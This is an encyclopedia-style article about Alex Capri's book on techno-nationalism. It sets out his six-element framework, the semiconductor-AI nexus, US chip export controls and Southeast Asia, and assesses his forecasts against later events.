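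Wiley, the publisher, dates the 544-page hardcover to September 2024, and the Singapore launch followed on 7 November. Academics tend to cite it as a 2025 book.

The table of contents lists 29 chapters in four parts. The first part sets out Capri's theory, then covers export controls and semiconductors. The second, on "power-multipliers", includes "The AI arms race" and also covers quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and drones. The rest of the book covers climate, electric cars and food, then universities, finance and diplomacy. Rob Atkinson, founder of the Washington think tank ITIF, praised the book as "almost like an encyclopedia" in the ITIF podcast *Decoding the Techno-Economic Power Struggle, With Alex Capri* (2025), recorded that April. The description fits, since the book draws on many separate papers.

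In the same podcast, Capri traced his interest in the subject to the early 2000s, when he was a consultant in China and heard executives discuss the country's five-year plans and its "return to greatness". He said it was apparent even then that "this wasn't going to end well". He may remember this worry as stronger than it was, since his work from before 2018 shows little sign of it.

### An older term

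The word "techno-nationalism" predates Capri's book. Robert Reich, an American policy scholar who later became labour secretary, published *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* in The Atlantic in 1987, when Americans feared competition from Japan. Fujitsu had just dropped a bid for the American chipmaker Fairchild after officials in Washington objected, even though a French-controlled company already owned Fairchild. Reich criticised the effort to keep American inventions from foreigners and thought the country would gain more by training its workers to use new technology. The economists Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson used the word in the title of their 1995 book, *Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*.

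*The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, a report by the think tank New America, shares Reich's title and also uses "techno-nationalism" as a criticism, in this case of the belief that national security should override other aims of technology policy, such as free expression. Capri uses the word mainly to describe what governments do, though he supports some of it.

Reinert (2025), writing on industrial policy and national security, traces techno-nationalism back to Friedrich List, a German economist who in 1841 described his country's relationship with industrial Britain as unequal. Reinert credits Capri with detailing how the technologies involved and China's role have changed since then.

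Capri's definition of techno-nationalism has hardly changed. The Hinrich Foundation's *Techno-nationalism and its impact on geopolitics and trade* (2023) describes his 2020 press briefing as covering the move to link innovation to "economic prosperity, social stability, and national security". In his later interview with the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents, he added that the world was returning to "a kind of mercantilist mindset". By February 2025, when he spoke to Osius, he had dropped mercantilism from the definition and made it one element of a larger framework. He now explains the link to social stability mostly through disinformation and social media.

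Almost any government with a science budget would fit this definition, and Capri accepts that every country is "susceptible". The six-element framework gives a clearer idea of which policies he means.

### The six elements

| Element | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain weaponisation | Use export controls, sanctions and investment checks to keep strategic goods from rivals | China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that go into magnets and electronics |
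| Strategic decoupling | Separate their supply chains in critical technologies | After US officials objected, the Pacific Light internet cable opened to Taiwan and the Philippines but not Hong Kong |
| Reshoring and ring-fencing | Bring production home or move it to trusted countries | Washington subsidises mineral processing in North America |
| Innovation mercantilism | Fund and protect strategic industries | The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $54.2 billion, mostly for semiconductors |
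| Tech diplomacy | Build alliances around technology | The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in limiting sales of chipmaking machines to China |
| Hybrid cold war | Trade with rivals while hacking them and spreading disinformation | Chinese hackers stole data on the American F-35 fighter |

Capri told Atkinson that weaponisation causes decoupling, and that the two together cause reshoring. A company that could lose a supplier overnight looks for another, preferably in a friendly country. But he also said that China had practised "preemptive decoupling" for decades by protecting its own industries and demanding technology from foreign investors. If so, decoupling came before the American controls and helped to provoke them.

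Weaponisation also applies to people. Global Neighbours, which hosted a talk by Capri in Vienna in May 2025, reports that he said universities were moving from open cooperation to more controlled arrangements, with limits on foreign talent.

Capri's main example of reshoring is rare earths. He told Osius that bringing the processing back to North America would take decades and would not be profitable without government money. He also said that even the Australian producer Lynas still depended heavily on China for processing. This overstated Lynas's dependence, because the company already separated most of its output in Malaysia, and in May 2025 it also began separating some of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths there.

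The phrase "innovation mercantilism" comes from Atkinson, as Capri acknowledged in the podcast. Atkinson has mostly used it for practices he considers unfair, such as forcing foreign companies to hand over technology. Capri applies it to large-scale state support for innovation in general, including support by the United States.

The hybrid cold war is less a policy than the setting for the other elements, and Capri left it out when he listed them for Osius. He illustrates it with the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. He says Pakistani contacts gave China access to the tail of a stealth helicopter that the Americans left behind, and that Chinese engineers combined what they learned from it with stolen data. China and Pakistan both denied that China had examined the wreck. Capri named WikiLeaks as his best source, but the diplomatic cables it began publishing in 2010 predate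 the raid, so they can support his account of the hacking but not of the helicopter.

### The feedback loop and the semiconductor-AI nexus

Capri uses the term "technology feedback loop" to explain how technological leadership builds on itself. Government, the armed forces, universities and companies work together, and each advance makes the next one easier. The state pays for research that is too risky or slow for private investors. Microchips developed this way in the early 1960s, when NASA and the US Air Force bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made, at prices few commercial customers would pay. Those orders helped manufacturers improve production and cut costs, and civilian buyers followed.

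In the interview with Erixon, Capri placed companies such as Microsoft, SpaceX and Amazon's cloud business in a "state–firm grey zone". They are private, but government contracts help them grow, and rival governments may treat them as targets. The published transcript twice shows Capri offering to "continue", once with "editing the remainder of the transcript". This looks like text left behind by a chatbot, so some of the wording may not be his.

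Capri counts 12 strategic technologies and puts semiconductors at the centre because the others depend on them. The link between semiconductors and AI, which he calls the "semiconductor-AI nexus", is the closest. Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of advanced chips in data centres. The United States and a few friendly countries control the supply of those chips, so the US government can influence who builds AI, even in countries that have no dispute with the United States.

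He extends the argument to the cables that connect data centres, telling Osius that 99% of the data in the cloud passes through undersea cables. That figure is usually given for data travelling between continents, and much cloud traffic never leaves the country where it starts.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was an early test of the nexus. Its cheap and capable model had attracted worldwide attention a month before the Osius interview, and Osius asked whether other countries could now manage without the best chips. Capri was doubtful, saying that DeepSeek had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia chips and had used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. He described the ChatGPT data it used as open source, but ChatGPT is a closed product, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competitors. He said it would be "a game changer" if countries could sidestep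 advanced chips, because Washington would lose much of its leverage.

In these interviews Capri treats AI mainly as a source of national power. The dangers he mentions are people using it for disinformation, cyberattacks or authoritarian control. He told Atkinson that democracies could misuse technology too and that allies should work together on rules for it. He did not discuss whether developers can keep advanced AI systems under control, a central question in AI safety. The chapter title "The AI arms race" and its place among the "power-multipliers" suggest a similar emphasis in the book, though the chapter may also cover that question.

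### Reviews and the dispute over industrial policy

The most detailed independent discussion of the book is the Asian Century Institute's *Techno-nationalism* (2025), a sympathetic essay that mostly summarises Capri's argument. It adds that Donald Trump's treatment of allies and his cuts to research funding were weakening the American position. Robert Huggins reviewed the book in the academic journal *Regional Studies* in 2025. Global Neighbours called the book a bestseller when announcing Capri as its guest, but gave no sales figures.

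Economists have long disputed the kind of industrial policy that Capri supports. *Scoring 50 Years of US Industrial Policy* (2021), by Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute, graded 18 American cases on whether they produced a competitive industry, saved jobs at a reasonable cost and advanced technology. Protection from imports seldom succeeded, while public funding of research had the best record. These results support the research side of Capri's feedback loop but lend less support to shielding a whole industry.

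One Hinrich Foundation paper on the CHIPS Act argues that attempts to ring-fence chipmaking "fly against economics", while another defends the law on the grounds that America once grew rich through industrial policy.

Capri replies that market prices leave out factors such as resilience, security and alliances. He told Erixon that the cheapest location for a factory may be a poor choice once governments consider these. He accepted that some subsidised ventures would fail, and called the process "techno-nationalist creative destruction". He described rare-earth processing to Osius as "essentially a type of public good".

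Capri has a point about security. A manufacturer choosing the cheapest supplier has little reason to consider how a wartime shortage would harm everyone else. That justifies some public spending, but not any particular amount or project. A stockpile, or a second supplier in an allied country, might give the same protection for less money than a new domestic industry. Processed rare earths are an ordinary product that companies buy and use up. The public good is a secure supply, and a subsidised plant is only one way to get it.

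### The 10-to-15-year lead

In February 2025 Capri told Osius that the United States and partners such as the Netherlands and Japan "probably" led by 10 to 15 years in the supply chains for the most advanced chips. He said the lead would last until somebody else worked out how to make the necessary machines and chemicals, or found another way to mass-produce such chips. In June, according to Erixon's transcript, he said China was "years—possibly decades" from mastering them.

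His estimate was about manufacturing, where China had already narrowed one gap. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips for Huawei came about five years after TSMC's. But SMIC relied on imported machines. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print fine patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, Capri's range may prove too long, although large-scale production would take longer than a first working chip.

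A country's computing capacity depends on both the number and the quality of the chips it can get. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy from abroad. This fits Capri's view of the chip shortage, though a shortfall in capacity cannot be converted into a number of years.

The gap in model quality is much smaller, with the best Chinese models only months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek has adapted some of its models to answer users' requests on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this doesn't show which chips it used to train them.

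Chinese companies have partly made up for scarce chips by distilling American models and renting computing power abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. Capri was right to doubt that DeepSeek had made advanced chips unnecessary. But a long lead in making chips has not produced a similar lead in AI, and his idea of a nexus overstates how tightly the two are connected.

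### Southeast Asia under scrutiny

Capri uses the term "middle-tier countries" for economies, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, that are central to supply chains but not major powers. In February 2025 he predicted that Washington would put Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Mexico "under the spotlight" and might block their access to technology. He singled out Malaysia because of its new data centres and Chinese investment.

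In November 2026 the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (CNA, *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*, 2026). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad, according to eNCA's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story. Garekar wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the rule could end the region's data centre boom.

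Capri had the region and the technology right, and two of his four countries were on the list. But the forecast was fairly safe, because a month before the interview the outgoing Biden administration had published a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most of the world, including Singapore and Malaysia. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, so Capri foresaw pressure returning in a different form.

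Capri had told Osius that these countries would try to avoid "a binary choice" between the powers. He predicted to Erixon that Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore would have to choose between American and Chinese partners, as the Emirati AI company G42 had.

In response, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help the United States check how companies used the chips and would act against firms that evaded the controls, according to Tham (2026) in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The two governments were already in contact over investigations into an alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips, the data centre company Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

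By 18 November, Singapore and the US had agreed to work on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, praised Singapore's cooperation in a briefing covered by AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

Singapore is moving towards American terms on advanced chips, but it has not had to give up its other business with China. So far, the choice Capri described has come up one technology at a time. Singapore's request for "trusted access" also answers the question he raised about DeepSeek, since a country that could build its data centres without American chips would have had little need to ask.

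### Two blocs, with exceptions

In June 2025 Capri told Erixon that the world was not entering "an era of full deglobalisation". He expected critical supply chains to split over five to ten years, with China and Russia on one side and the G7 and its partners on the other, while the two sides would still trade ordinary goods such as shoes and shampoo. In April, when US tariffs on China were well above 100%, he had told Atkinson that a deal might bring them down. On 12 May the two governments announced large temporary cuts.

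American chip policy has since been less consistent than a split into two blocs would suggest. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, America's main rival, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* treats this as a sign that deal-making was displacing a consistent technology strategy. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. Less than a year after the H200 approval, Washington imposed new licence requirements on Singapore, a security partner.

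DeepSeek's work with Huawei chips fits the forecast better, because it helps China build an AI supply chain with fewer American parts. The H200 sales count against it, and Capri's timetable runs to at least 2030.

His clearest forecasting error was about alliances. He admitted to Atkinson in April 2025 that he "was not prepared for" Trump's abandonment of cooperation with allies on technology and security. He thought then that Europe and Canada might try to rebuild a free-trade system without the United States. Two months later he told Erixon that transatlantic ties would hold in the long run.

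He still thinks the United States needs its partners. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* supports this view, concluding that only a coalition can match the scale of China's huge protected market and vast production capacity. But Chen (2026), in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, wrote from Singapore that Washington was increasingly willing to act alone over high-end chips, even at the expense of allies and partners.
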